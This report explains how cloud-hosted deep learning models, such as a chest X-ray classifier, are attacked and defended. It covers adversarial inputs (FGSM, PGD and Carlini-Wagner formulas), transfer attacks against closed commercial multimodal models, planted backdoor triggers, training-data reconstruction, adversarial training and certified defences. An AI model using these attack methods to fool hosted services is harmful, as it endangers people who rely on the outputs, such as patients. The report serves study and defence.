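# Adversarial inputs, training-data reconstruction and hidden-trigger backdoors in cloud-hosted deep learning models

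## How cloud models are served and where they can be attacked

A deep learning model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers tuned automatically on examples, rather than from rules written by a programmer. Such models read X-rays, recognise faces, transcribe speech and write text. Many organisations use them by sending data over a network to a company that runs the model and charges per request. This business is called machine learning as a service. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes it as cloud platforms on which customers can train, fine-tune, evaluate or simply use a model. The customer's program connects to the model through an API (application programming interface), which specifies the format of inputs and outputs.

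Attackers can target a cloud-hosted model without breaking into the servers. They can alter an input, often too slightly for a person to notice, until the model gives a wrong answer. They can also study the model's answers to recover some of its training data, which may include patients' scans or private messages. Someone who can reach the training process can plant a hidden trigger, a pattern or phrase that makes the model behave as the attacker chooses, while the model works normally on inputs without it. How well these attacks work depends on what the attacker can send, see and alter, which depends on how the service is built.

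### One request, from upload to invoice

A hospital might subscribe to a chest X-ray classifier in the cloud. Its software would upload a scan with an account key, and a gateway would handle the request first. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes the gateway of a language-model service, which authenticates the caller, limits how often each account can send requests, applies content rules, returns the answer and bills for it. An image service needs much the same functions.

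The service then resizes the scan, because a typical image model accepts only one size. The scans in ChestX-ray14, a public research collection, are grey images of 1024 by 1024 pixels. The pipeline in *Deep Generative Classifiers for Thoracic Disease Diagnosis with Chest X-ray Images* (2018) converts them to three colour channels, shrinks them to 256 by 256, crops out the central 224 by 224 and rescales the values. The result is 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. Because the shrinking turns every sixteen original pixels into one, an attacker's change to a single pixel of the uploaded file may fade or vanish before it reaches the model.

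The model is a long chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by stored numbers, called parameters or weights, adds up the results and passes them through a simple non-linear function. DenseNet-121, a popular network for this kind of work, has about 7 million weights in the chest X-ray versions that appear in *Diagnosing COVID-19 Severity from Chest X-Ray Images Using ViT and CNN Architectures* (2025). These versions come from *TorchXRayVision* (2021), an open-source library whose main classifiers have 18 outputs, one for each possible finding.

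The last layer outputs a raw score for each finding, called the logit, which can be any number. The service converts it into a confidence between 0 and 1. A patient can have several conditions at once, so a chest X-ray model usually treats each finding separately and computes 1/(1 + e^(−z)) from the logit z. A logit of 2 becomes a confidence of 0.88, and a logit of −3 becomes 0.05. If the model must choose exactly one class (cat, dog or horse), the usual formula is the softmax, which divides e^z for each class by the sum of e^z over all classes, so that the confidences add up to 1. Confidence measures only how strongly the model's calculation favours an answer. Models can be very confident and wrong, so a confidence of 0.88 does not mean that 88% of such patients have the condition.

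Two more terms belong to training. The loss is a number that measures how bad an answer is. If a scan does show pneumonia, a common choice is −ln(p), where p is the confidence the model gave to pneumonia: 0.13 for the good answer above and about 3.05 for the bad one. The gradient lists, for every number that went into the calculation, how fast the loss would change if that number moved a little. During training, a program computes the gradient for all 7 million parameters and nudges each one in the direction that lowers the loss:

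θ ← θ − η ∇θ ℓ(f_θ(x), y)

Here θ stands for the parameters, x for the scan, y for the correct label, f_θ(x) for the model's answer, ℓ for the loss and η for a small step size. The program repeats this update over many scans. An attacker can run the same calculation but keep the parameters fixed and change the scan's pixels to *raise* the loss. The gradient attacks in the next section are based on this.

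In the last stage before returning results to the hospital, the service may round the scores, drop the low ones, or send doubtful cases to a person. Rekognition, the image-analysis service of Amazon's cloud business AWS, lets customers set a confidence threshold below which a prediction goes to human reviewers, according to AWS's *Amazon Rekognition FAQs*. This matters to an attacker because a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.55 may go to a reviewer, while one at 0.97 probably will not. Finally, the service logs the request and charges for it.

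### Four kinds of service

Some cloud customers are in a different position from the hospital. Customers may bring their own data or their own model, and what they can see and change varies greatly.

| Service | What the customer sees | What the customer can change |
|---|---|---|
| Ready-made model behind an API | Labels or text, often with scores | The input, and a few settings such as a threshold |
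| Model trained on the customer's data | Labels and scores from its own custom model | The training examples and their labels, and later the inputs |
| Customer's own model on rented machines | Parameters, code, gradients and logs, but not the provider's hardware and system software underneath | Anything about the model |
| Fine-tuning service | Outputs and training metrics, but not the parameters | The examples that adjust the provider's model, and some training settings |

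Amazon sells the second kind as Rekognition Custom Labels, which builds a classifier for objects specific to the customer's business. Customers can use the trained model and, since August 2022, copy it from one AWS account to another in the same region (AWS, *Amazon Rekognition Custom Labels now offers the ability to copy trained computer vision models*, 2022). Neither gives them the model's parameters in a file.

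Fine-tuning means further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. OpenAI's *Fine Tuning* reference pages show that customers get a list of jobs, along with checkpoints (saved stages of the tuned model) that are ready to use through the API. OpenAI is phasing out this service and notified developers of changes to its availability on May 7, 2026. According to a post on its developer forum, *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, active customers can start new training jobs until January 6, 2027, and tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the base model underneath.

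The table leaves out customers who buy access from a reseller that claims to pass their requests on to a well-known model. Zhou and colleagues point out that these customers cannot check that claim without an added verification mechanism.

### Who can attack, and what they can reach

Security researchers first sort attackers by their access to the model. A white-box attacker knows the model's parameters and can compute gradients directly, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. Some attackers fall between the two, for example because they know the architecture but not the parameters. Duddu, He and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Colluding Adversaries in Machine Learning Pipelines*, divide black-box access further by whether the model returns only the winning label, the top few scores, or the confidence for every class. More detailed outputs generally make an attack easier.

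Whether a model is a black box or a white box depends on the attacker's access. The hospital has only black-box access to its classifier, while the engineer who maintains it has white-box access. A stranger may also have close to white-box access. Anyone can download TorchXRayVision's trained models from GitHub, a public code-sharing site, so if a company put one of them behind an API without changing it, an attacker who guessed this would already have the parameters.

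**An ordinary user** with an account and a budget can send any image the API accepts and save every response. This is enough for black-box adversarial-input attacks and for many attempts to recover training data.

A data supplier may be a clinic that contributes scans, a labelling contractor, or the owner of a website whose pictures end up in a training set. Suppliers can insert or alter training examples, and some also control the labels. This can be enough to poison a model, even if the supplier never interacts with the finished version.

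**A model supplier** provides the pretrained network on which the service builds, and has access to its parameters and sometimes to the code that loads them. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting Ecosystems* (2026) distinguishes a malicious developer who uploads a harmful model from a criminal who hijacks a reputable maintainer's account. The second case is worse for the buyer, because checking the author's name does not help. A later section covers how a planted model reaches a service.

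**Another tenant** can sometimes obtain a customer's information, because cloud machines serve many customers at once. Zhou and colleagues report an audit from the second half of 2024 that covered 17 commercial providers of language-model APIs. Eight stored computation from the opening of a prompt for reuse, and seven of those shared the store across users. A request that begins like someone else's then gets a faster response, so an attacker can test guesses about another user's prompt by timing the responses. Our X-ray classifier has no prompts to leak this way. But a tenant who can run programs on the same physical machine can try other attacks, such as rowhammer, which disturbs memory cells through rapid repeated access and can expose secrets stored nearby.

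**The provider's staff** can potentially reach everything, including incoming scans, outgoing answers, parameters and logs. Researchers who build defences consider this attacker more often than researchers who study attacks. In the 120 studies that Zhou and colleagues coded, the provider or a middleman is the adversary in 20 of 50 defence papers but in only 6 of 70 attack and measurement papers. There is therefore rather little evidence on how often providers misbehave, and this lack of evidence does not show that they behave well.

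### The three threats in NIST's terms

The standard vocabulary comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, classify attacks by the stage at which they happen (training or deployment), the property they violate, and what the attacker knows and can do. For models that predict or classify, the properties are availability (the service works when people need it), integrity (it does what its owner intended) and privacy. NIST's use of "privacy" includes the secrecy of the model itself, which other security fields would call confidentiality. For generative models, NIST adds a fourth category, misuse, which covers attacks that get around restrictions on what the system may produce.

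In this scheme, *evasion* means altering an input so that the model makes an error, and the altered input is an adversarial example. Evasion happens at the deployment stage and violates integrity. The attacker must control the input and either have knowledge of the model or be able to query it.

*Data reconstruction* also happens at deployment, but it violates privacy because the attacker recovers the content of training records. Membership inference, a weaker attack, only establishes whether a given record was in the training set, which can be harmful enough if the set consists of patients with one disease. Ordinary cloud security does little to prevent these attacks. Luqman, Mahesh and Chattopadhyay (2024), in *Privacy and Security Implications of Cloud-Based AI Services*, catalogue how the large providers encrypt data in storage, on the network and increasingly during computation. They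 note that a model trained on private data can still leak it through legitimate answers, even if the data stays encrypted.

An attacker plants a *backdoor* during training, usually through poisoned data, and activates it at deployment by putting the trigger into an input. This violates integrity. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data and the test inputs, although an attacker who controls the training code can also plant a backdoor. In the X-ray service, the clinic that supplied bad scans and the person who later uploads a scan with the trigger must therefore be the same party or be working together.

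### How large is a small change?

Research on adversarial examples nearly always limits how much the attacker may change the input, which requires a way to measure the change. Suppose an image has three pixels, with brightness values 100, 150 and 200 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. If an attacker changes them to 103, 146 and 200, the change, written δ, is (3, −4, 0).

The L2 measure is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squares, so here it is √(9 + 16 + 0) = 5. The L∞ measure ("L-infinity") is the largest single change, which here is 4. A change of (4, 4, 4) has the same L∞ size, but its L2 size is about 6.9. An L∞ limit therefore lets the attacker change every pixel, as long as no pixel changes much. An L2 limit restricts the combined size of the changes, so the attacker can change a few pixels heavily or many lightly.

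The limit is the perturbation budget, ε. A common L∞ budget is 8/255, or eight brightness steps per colour value, roughly 3% of the full range. An attacker who changes all 150,528 values in our X-ray by that much makes a change with an L2 size of 8/255 × √150,528, or about 12.2, when brightness runs from 0 to 1. L∞ and L2 budgets are therefore hard to compare across papers. The size of a budget also depends on the pixel scale. TorchXRayVision's models expect pixel values from −1024 to 1024, so the same eight steps become a change of about 64.

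Neither L2 nor L∞ captures what a radiologist would notice. A brightness change of eight steps spread thinly over a lung may be invisible, and a two-degree rotation that wouldn't bother a radiologist can be very large in both measures. Researchers use them because they are exact and easy to compute with.

### What hosting changes

Attackers cannot access the parameters of a cloud-hosted model, so they have to estimate its gradient from its answers or use the gradient of another model. Zhou and colleagues recount how Carlini and colleagues nevertheless used detailed probability outputs to recover one layer of OpenAI's production models for less than $20. Providers then restricted the features that had made this possible. The amount of detail in an answer therefore affects the model's security as well as its convenience for customers.

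The provider can also monitor for suspicious queries, add noise to the outputs and limit access, which Zhao and colleagues list among the available defences. The provider cannot use these defences once someone has downloaded the model to their own computer.

The price of queries is a weak obstacle to attackers. In the worked example on its pricing page, AWS's *Amazon Rekognition* charges $0.0010 per image for the first million images a month. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box evasion attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, which would cost less than a dollar at that rate. A specialised medical service would presumably charge more, and a live system with resizing and rate limits may take more queries than a laboratory model, but a cost of this order would keep almost nobody out.

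For a long time, few researchers studied hosted models specifically. *Securing Machine Learning in the Cloud* (2020), a systematic review, found 31 relevant papers among 4,384 records.

The hospital cannot inspect the inside of its classifier for a backdoor, and it cannot easily tell whether today's model is the one it tested last month. Zhou and colleagues cite a mid-2024 audit in which Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints (separate API addresses, each serving one model) that nine companies used to offer versions of Meta's openly available Llama models. The outputs of 11 endpoints differed statistically from those of the weights Meta had released. The auditors could detect this only because they had the original weights for comparison. With a closed model, a customer can at most compare the service's current answers with its earlier ones.

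Stronger checks exist, including hardware that attests to what it is running, which slows most language-model queries by less than 7% on one generation of Nvidia chips. But the provider has to switch it on. Zhou and colleagues examined ten cryptographic or hardware protections against a provider, and a customer can't adopt any of them without the provider's cooperation.

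## How small input changes cause errors and how training resists them

A very small change to a scan can make the X-ray classifier get it wrong because a scan contains so many pixel values. The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a model much simpler than DenseNet-121, with a single layer that multiplies each of the 150,528 pixel values by a weight and adds the products to get the logit for pneumonia. This logit is w·x, where w is the list of weights and x is the list of pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1.

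To hide the pneumonia, an attacker who may change each value by at most ε would subtract ε wherever the weight is positive and add ε wherever it is negative. Each change lowers the score, and the total drop is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, written ε‖w‖₁.

If the absolute weights average 0.001, their sum is about 150.5. With ε = 4/255, the score moves by 150.5 × 4/255 = 2.36. A score of 1.5 becomes −0.86 and the confidence falls from 82% to 30%, although no pixel value has moved by more than four brightness steps. (Pixels that are already fully black or white can move only one way, so the drop in a real scan would be somewhat smaller.)

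Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect on the score, because the effects of the individual changes mostly cancel. If every weight has an absolute size of 0.001 and the attacker picks the sign of each change at random, the score typically moves by about 0.006, nearly 400 times less than if the signs matched those of the weights.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that the limit ε on each pixel's change stays the same as images get larger, while the effect on the score can grow in proportion to the number of pixels. They tested this on logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum z through 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Their model told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%, which rose to 99% at ε = 0.25, though people can still read digits altered that much.

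### Attacks that follow the gradient

A deep network is not a weighted sum, but close to any one image it often behaves roughly like one. The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels then takes the place of w. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes this gradient once and moves every value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(f_θ(x), y))

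This is the untargeted form, which makes the correct label y less likely and accepts any wrong answer. In the targeted form the attacker picks a label t and lowers the loss for it. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey, gives the formula:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(f_θ(x), t))

In the best-known example, changing each pixel value by at most one brightness step made GoogLeNet, an image classifier, label a panda as a gibbon. Goodfellow and colleagues also altered images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using ε = 0.25. A small neural network misclassified 89.4% of them, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

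FGSM relies on the gradient staying the same all the way across the budget. In a network with many layers it usually doesn't, so projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

δ ← Π(δ + α · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y)))

Here δ is the change so far, α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which replaces a change outside the budget with the nearest one inside it. For an L∞ budget, the projection clips each value of the change to between −ε and ε. If ε is eight brightness levels and α is two, five upward steps would raise a pixel by 10, but the projection limits the increase to 8. For an L2 budget, the projection shrinks the whole change by one factor, so a change of (3, −4, 0) under a limit of 2.5 becomes (1.5, −2, 0). PGD usually starts at a random point inside the budget, and an attacker can run it from several starting points and keep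 the most harmful result. The targeted form steps down the gradient of the loss for t.

Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner took a different approach in 2016. They did not fix the budget in advance, but searched for the smallest change that works, by minimising

‖δ‖₂² + c · g(x + δ)

while keeping every pixel value in the valid range. In the targeted form, with Z_i as the logit for class i,

g(x′) = max( max_{i≠t} Z_i(x′) − Z_t(x′), −κ )

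Suppose the logits are 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 1 for horse, and the attacker wants "dog". Then g is 5 − 3 = 2. Once the dog logit overtakes the cat logit, g falls to zero or below, and the search can focus on shrinking δ. A positive κ adds a safety margin. The attacker tries different values of c to find a small one that still succeeds. For an untargeted attack, the inner term becomes Z_y(x′) − max_{i≠y} Z_i(x′), the lead of the correct class over its closest rival.

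Using logits matters when a model's confidence is very high. If its confidence in the correct class is 0.999999999, the gradient of the ordinary loss shrinks to about a billionth of its usual size, and rounding errors can exceed it. The gradient of the difference between two logits does not shrink this way.

### Why such inputs exist

The linear explanation shows how tiny changes add up, but it doesn't fully explain why a trained model puts weight on patterns that people can't see. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that models learn to use these patterns because they predict the label.

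"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. In a task with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robustly useful if that average stays positive after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to each image. Suppose a fine texture in lung scans has an average of 0.3, and an attacker can lower it by 0.8. The worst-case average is −0.5, so the texture now indicates the wrong label on average. The shape of a cloudy patch in the lung might average 0.6 and drop by only 0.1, to 0.5, which makes it robustly useful. Ordinary training rewards a model for using both features, but an attacker can exploit only the texture.

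Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea by building new training sets from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. For one set, they used an adversarially trained model, which already resisted attacks. For each training image, they chose a second image regardless of label and adjusted its pixels until the resistant model's next-to-last layer responded as it had to the original. An ordinary model trained on the adjusted images did well on both clean and attacked test photos. Another model, trained on a set built the same way but with a non-resistant model, had good accuracy on clean photos but almost no resistance to attacks.

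In their other, more surprising experiment, they perturbed each photo slightly until an ordinary model gave it a chosen wrong label, and then stored the photo under that label. A dog that the model took for a cat, for example, was stored under "cat", so the set looks completely mislabelled to a person. Yet a new model trained only on these photos did well on the normal test set. The perturbations must therefore have contained information that also helps to recognise real cats, which meaningless glitches in one model would be unlikely to provide.

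However, some adversarial examples do not exploit predictive features. Ilyas and colleagues themselves note that Nakkiran constructed such examples. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and treats them as blind spots of one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the hidden features are in general. If they were as informative as natural features, a model should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone.

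A more recent explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting the features overlap. Suppose one feature overlaps by 0.05 with each of 200 others. An attacker who increases each of the 200 by 0.1 raises the first feature by 200 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 1. Many small changes again add up, this time across features instead of pixels.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in toy networks that represent 100 features with only 20 units. When they made features rarer in the data, the networks represented more of them and generally became easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet18, a real image network, they could measure superposition only indirectly and could not vary it to test its effect on robustness. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial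 Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, found in synthetic settings that the perturbations PGD finds align with those that theory predicts from the overlaps between features.

These accounts can all be partly right. Gorton and Lewis interpret the perturbations in the mislabelled-photo experiment as encoding overlapping combinations of useful circuits, which is compatible with Ilyas and colleagues' main finding. The causal evidence for superposition comes from toy models, so the evidence that predictive features matter in real image classifiers currently seems stronger.

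### Training on attacked inputs

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. It looks for the parameters that solve

min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The inner part finds the allowed change to a given image that raises the loss most. E averages this loss over the data, and the outer part adjusts the parameters to reduce that average. In practice, a program runs PGD on each batch of images and then makes an ordinary training update on the altered copies. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, use ten PGD steps of 2/255 and calculate that such an attack makes each training iteration take nine times as much computation.

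Goodfellow and colleagues had used a version that needed less computation and gave equal weight to the loss on clean images and the loss on FGSM images. It cut their network's error rate on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on images with random noise of the same size left the error rate between 86% and 91%, as expected if the effects of random changes cancel out.

But 17.9% is the error rate under the same one-step attack the network trained on. PGD and FGSM only approximate the inner maximum, and if the approximation is poor, the model learns to resist the wrong inputs. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reports an example from text, using spam filters built from Pythia, a family of open language models. After training against a weak attack that uses random tokens (word fragments), no filter of any size met the target of holding a stronger, gradient-guided attack to a success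 rate of 10% or less.

Many researchers now use a loss called TRADES, which adds a penalty, weighted by a setting β, for answers that change under attack. When Wu, Song and colleagues raised β from 2 to 6 in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, clean accuracy fell by about two points while robust accuracy stayed near 71%. A heavier penalty therefore doesn't always give more protection. Adversarial training can also affect the privacy of the training data, which a later section covers.

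### Why many defences failed

Hundreds of other defences looked good at first, but some offered almost no protection, often because they hid the gradient. If our X-ray service rounded every pixel to one of eight brightness levels, the rounding step's output would be flat almost everywhere, so the gradient would be zero and PGD would have no direction to follow. The attack would fail and the model would look robust, but the harmful inputs would still exist.

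An attacker can get past the rounding step by running the real model forwards and, when computing the gradient, treating that step as if it returned its input unchanged. If a defence adds randomness, the attacker can average gradients over many runs. The attacker can also compute the attack on a similar model or use an attack that needs no gradient. These last two methods also work against a hosted API, which does not expose gradients, as the next sections explain.

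RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, records how several such defences performed on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 8/255. It reports robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under attack. A 2020 defence that passes on only the strongest activations in each layer had 18.5% robust accuracy in the standard test, but 7.4% after 30 restarts of a gradient-free attack. A 2021 defence that added a new block to an adversarially trained network scored 71.28%, but this fell to 64.20% when evaluators also used attacks computed on the original network.

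MeanSparse (2024) adds a component that suppresses small variations in a network's internal features. It appeared to raise the best model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%, but under an attack that works around the component's missing gradients, the figure is 73.10%, slightly worse than the model without it. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still gives 75.28% for the most robust model on this test.

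Other defences seemed to work only because the attacks used to test them were too weak. One defence from a leading computer-vision conference in 2019 scores 0.28% on RobustBench, and another from a leading machine-learning conference in 2020 scores 0.26%. An undefended model scores 0.0%.

Carlini and colleagues responded in 2019 with a checklist. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises it as saying that evaluators should tailor attacks to the defence, use several kinds, and check that each attack has run long enough to converge. AutoAttack automates part of this. It combines two improved versions of PGD, one targeted and one untargeted, with a targeted attack that looks for a nearby decision boundary and a gradient-free method called Square Attack.

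RobustBench tests every entry with AutoAttack and excludes defences with zero gradients, random outputs or an internal optimisation loop, because these often make gradient attacks harder without making the model more robust. It also accepts results from stronger, tailored attacks and ranks models by the lowest accuracy anyone has demonstrated. This accuracy is an upper limit on true robustness, since a better attack can lower it.

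### The best scores and what they cost

As of April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench is Bartoldson and colleagues' network, which correctly classifies 93.68% of unaltered images and 73.71% of images under attack (its robust accuracy). The adversarially trained model that Madry and colleagues published in 2018 has 44.04% robust accuracy on the same test. Wu and colleagues report a slightly higher score than the top model's for a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches), but that model is not in the April ranking.

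*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports the highest figures on ImageNet-1K, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. ImageNet tests normally use half the CIFAR budget, so the rows below are not directly comparable.

| Dataset and L∞ budget | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |
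| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wu and colleagues | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), 8/255 | Top entry on RobustBench | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), 8/255 | Wu and colleagues | 82.45% | 44.07% |
| ImageNet-1K, 4/255 | Wang and colleagues | 83.9% | 71.0% |

Most robust models make more mistakes on unaltered inputs than normally trained models do. Bunzel compared 186 robust models with normally trained ones. Where a normal model of the same design was available, the robust ones were on average 7.9 percentage points less accurate on clean CIFAR-10 photos, 14 points less accurate on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet. Only two robust models were more accurate than their counterparts, each by about 0.4 points. A hospital would have to weigh extra misdiagnoses in routine use against protection from an attack that may never happen.

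### Whether scale will solve it

Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far larger models and more data could take adversarial training. They trained networks of 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images and fitted the loss with a formula of this kind:

L = A/N^a + B/D^b + E

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as N and D grow, but E stays constant. The fit implies that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levels off near 90%, and that reaching human performance would take around 10^30 arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips. The paper's record model used a little over 10^21 operations.

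Three team members and GPT-4 then tried to label the 2,629 attacked test images that the team's best model got wrong. They found that 727 no longer showed the original object clearly enough to count as valid, and some looked unmistakably like something else. If people could label all the other test images correctly, average human accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau. Three people are a very small sample, so the match may be partly luck. Still, part of the remaining gap on CIFAR-10 seems to come from attacks that change what the picture shows.

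Wang and colleagues got more encouraging results on ImageNet. They trained a billion-parameter model on more than a billion images. To reduce the computation, they used shrunken images and a two-step attack for most of the training, then full-size images and three-step attacks for a short final stage. Robust accuracy rose from the previous best of 59.6% to 71.0%, with about 12 times the computation, and they saw no sign of saturation. This doesn't refute the CIFAR-10 plateau, because the dataset, compute budget and type of network were all different.

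Using more data and larger models without adversarial training helps less. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Ten times as much data cut the attack success rate by 3.2% on average, and a model ten times larger cut it by 13.4%. These figures probably overstate the models' robustness, because the attacks used masks and image corruptions, which are much weaker than PGD.

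Using more computation for each answer can also help. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports a notable benefit for lightly hardened models that handle both images and text, but only when the limit on pixel changes was lowered to 16/255. The proposed explanation is that extra reasoning helps when the attacked image still resembles the training data.

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether robust models classify images more as people do, as might be expected if adversarial training removes features that people don't use. Using four robust ImageNet classifiers, the researchers generated 1,008 images to which two of the classifiers confidently gave different labels, such as lion and race car, and asked 60 people to choose between the labels. Each classifier matched the human answers about half the time, partly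 because two classifiers that always disagree must average exactly 50% between them. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust models that played no part in generating the images. They matched individual people's answers 67.3% of the time, while people matched one another's 81.3% of the time, so a gap remained, at least on images built to expose it.

### A guarantee from random noise

All the robust accuracies in the table depend on which attacks have been tried. Randomized smoothing offers a proof of robustness instead. The service makes many copies of an input and adds independent random noise, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, to every pixel of each copy. It then classifies all the copies and returns the most common answer.

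Let pA be the probability that the model gives the leading answer A on a noisy copy, and pB the probability of the runner-up B. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z, so that Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28. The noisy copies form a cloud around the original image, and an attacker's change of L2 length r slides the whole cloud by that distance. If r is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the answers can't shift much. In the worst case pA falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ), while pB rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ). Since Φ always increases, A keeps its lead as long as

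Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ > Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ

Solving for r gives the radius within which no attack can change the answer, a result that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019:

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, R is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. The guarantee covers every change up to that size, including changes made by attacks not yet invented.

A radius of 0.64 is small for an X-ray. The change in the first example, 4/255 on each of 150,528 values, has an L2 size of about 6.1, almost ten times the radius. Spread evenly, a change of 0.64 comes to less than half a brightness step per value. More noise would enlarge the radius, but reaching 6.1 with the same probabilities would take σ = 4.75 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. No model could classify a scan under that much noise. Even at σ = 0.5, the model needs training on noisy images to keep pA high.

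Other methods prove robustness directly for L∞ budgets, but they also greatly reduce clean accuracy. RobustBench lists one network from 2020 with a clean accuracy of 44.73% on CIFAR-10 and a provable robust accuracy of 32.24% at 8/255.

Smoothing is also expensive to run because the service has to estimate pA from many noisy copies of the input. Even if 100,000 copies all produce the same answer, the service can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that pA is at least 0.99993, which limits R to about 1.9 at σ = 0.5. At Rekognition's list price of $0.001 per image, 100,000 runs would cost $100 for a single scan.

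## Perturbations computed on another model and sent to the cloud

An attacker who can't see a hosted model's parameters can compute a perturbation on another model, called a surrogate, and upload the altered image. The perturbation transfers if it also fools the hosted model. The provider may receive only one ordinary-looking request, so it can't stop the attack by watching for a suspicious series of queries.

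### Computing a change that transfers

The attacker starts by choosing surrogates that do roughly the same job as the target. Against our X-ray classifier, the freely downloadable TorchXRayVision networks would be a natural choice. Against a multimodal model, which takes both images and text and answers in text, researchers mostly use public image encoders. These turn a picture into a list of numbers, called its features, and pictures with similar content get similar features. *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combines models trained in different ways, so a weakness they all share is less likely to be specific to one training method. CLIP was trained to match pictures with captions, InternVL3 to process pictures and text together, and DINOv2 to represent pictures without any text.

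The attacker then searches for one change that works on all the surrogates at once. If they are classifiers, the search tries to solve

max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} Σ_m w_m · E_T [ ℓ(f_m(T(x + δ)), y) ]

Here f_m is one of the surrogates, w_m is its weight in the total, and E_T is the average over random transformations T, such as a crop or a change of brightness. In practice, a program takes the same small steps as PGD, but averages the gradient over several models and transformed copies before each step.

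A multimodal model has no fixed list of labels, so the attacker picks a second picture as the target and alters the first image to bring its features closer to the target's. The usual distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two feature vectors. It is 0 when the vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. For example, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have a cosine of 0.6 and a distance of 0.4.

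The transformations matter because the attacker doesn't know what the service does to an image before the model receives it. Suppose the service shrinks a scan by averaging blocks of 4 by 4 pixels, and the attacker has moved every pixel up or down by eight brightness steps. The average typically moves by only about two steps if the signs within a block are random, but by the full eight if they are all the same. JPEG compression also discards fine detail and keeps broad patterns.

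Optimising over many transformed copies of an image favours perturbations that still work after the image is transformed. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, use five copies at every step, with brightness ranging from a quarter to four times the original and random shifts in colour balance. Without these copies, their average success rate against six commercial models fell from 85.5% to 67.5%.

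### Why models share weaknesses

Ilyas and colleagues argue that models rely on faint patterns that predict the label. If so, two models with similar training data will tend to learn many of the same patterns, and an attack that exploits those shared patterns will work on both.

The linear model from the previous section shows how much overlap an attacker needs. Moving every pixel by 4/255 in the worst direction lowered that model's pneumonia score by 2.36. Suppose all the weights have the same size, and the surrogate's weights have the same sign as the target's for 60% of the pixels. Changes to those pixels lower the target's score, while changes to the other 40% raise it. The net drop is 20% of 2.36, or 0.47, so a score of 1.5 falls only to 1.03, and the model still reports pneumonia with 74% confidence.

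With a budget of 16/255 the drop is four times as large, so the score falls to −0.39 and the confidence to 40%. A large budget can therefore make up for a fairly weak resemblance. This may be one reason recent transfer attacks commonly use 16/255, twice the usual budget for CIFAR-10.

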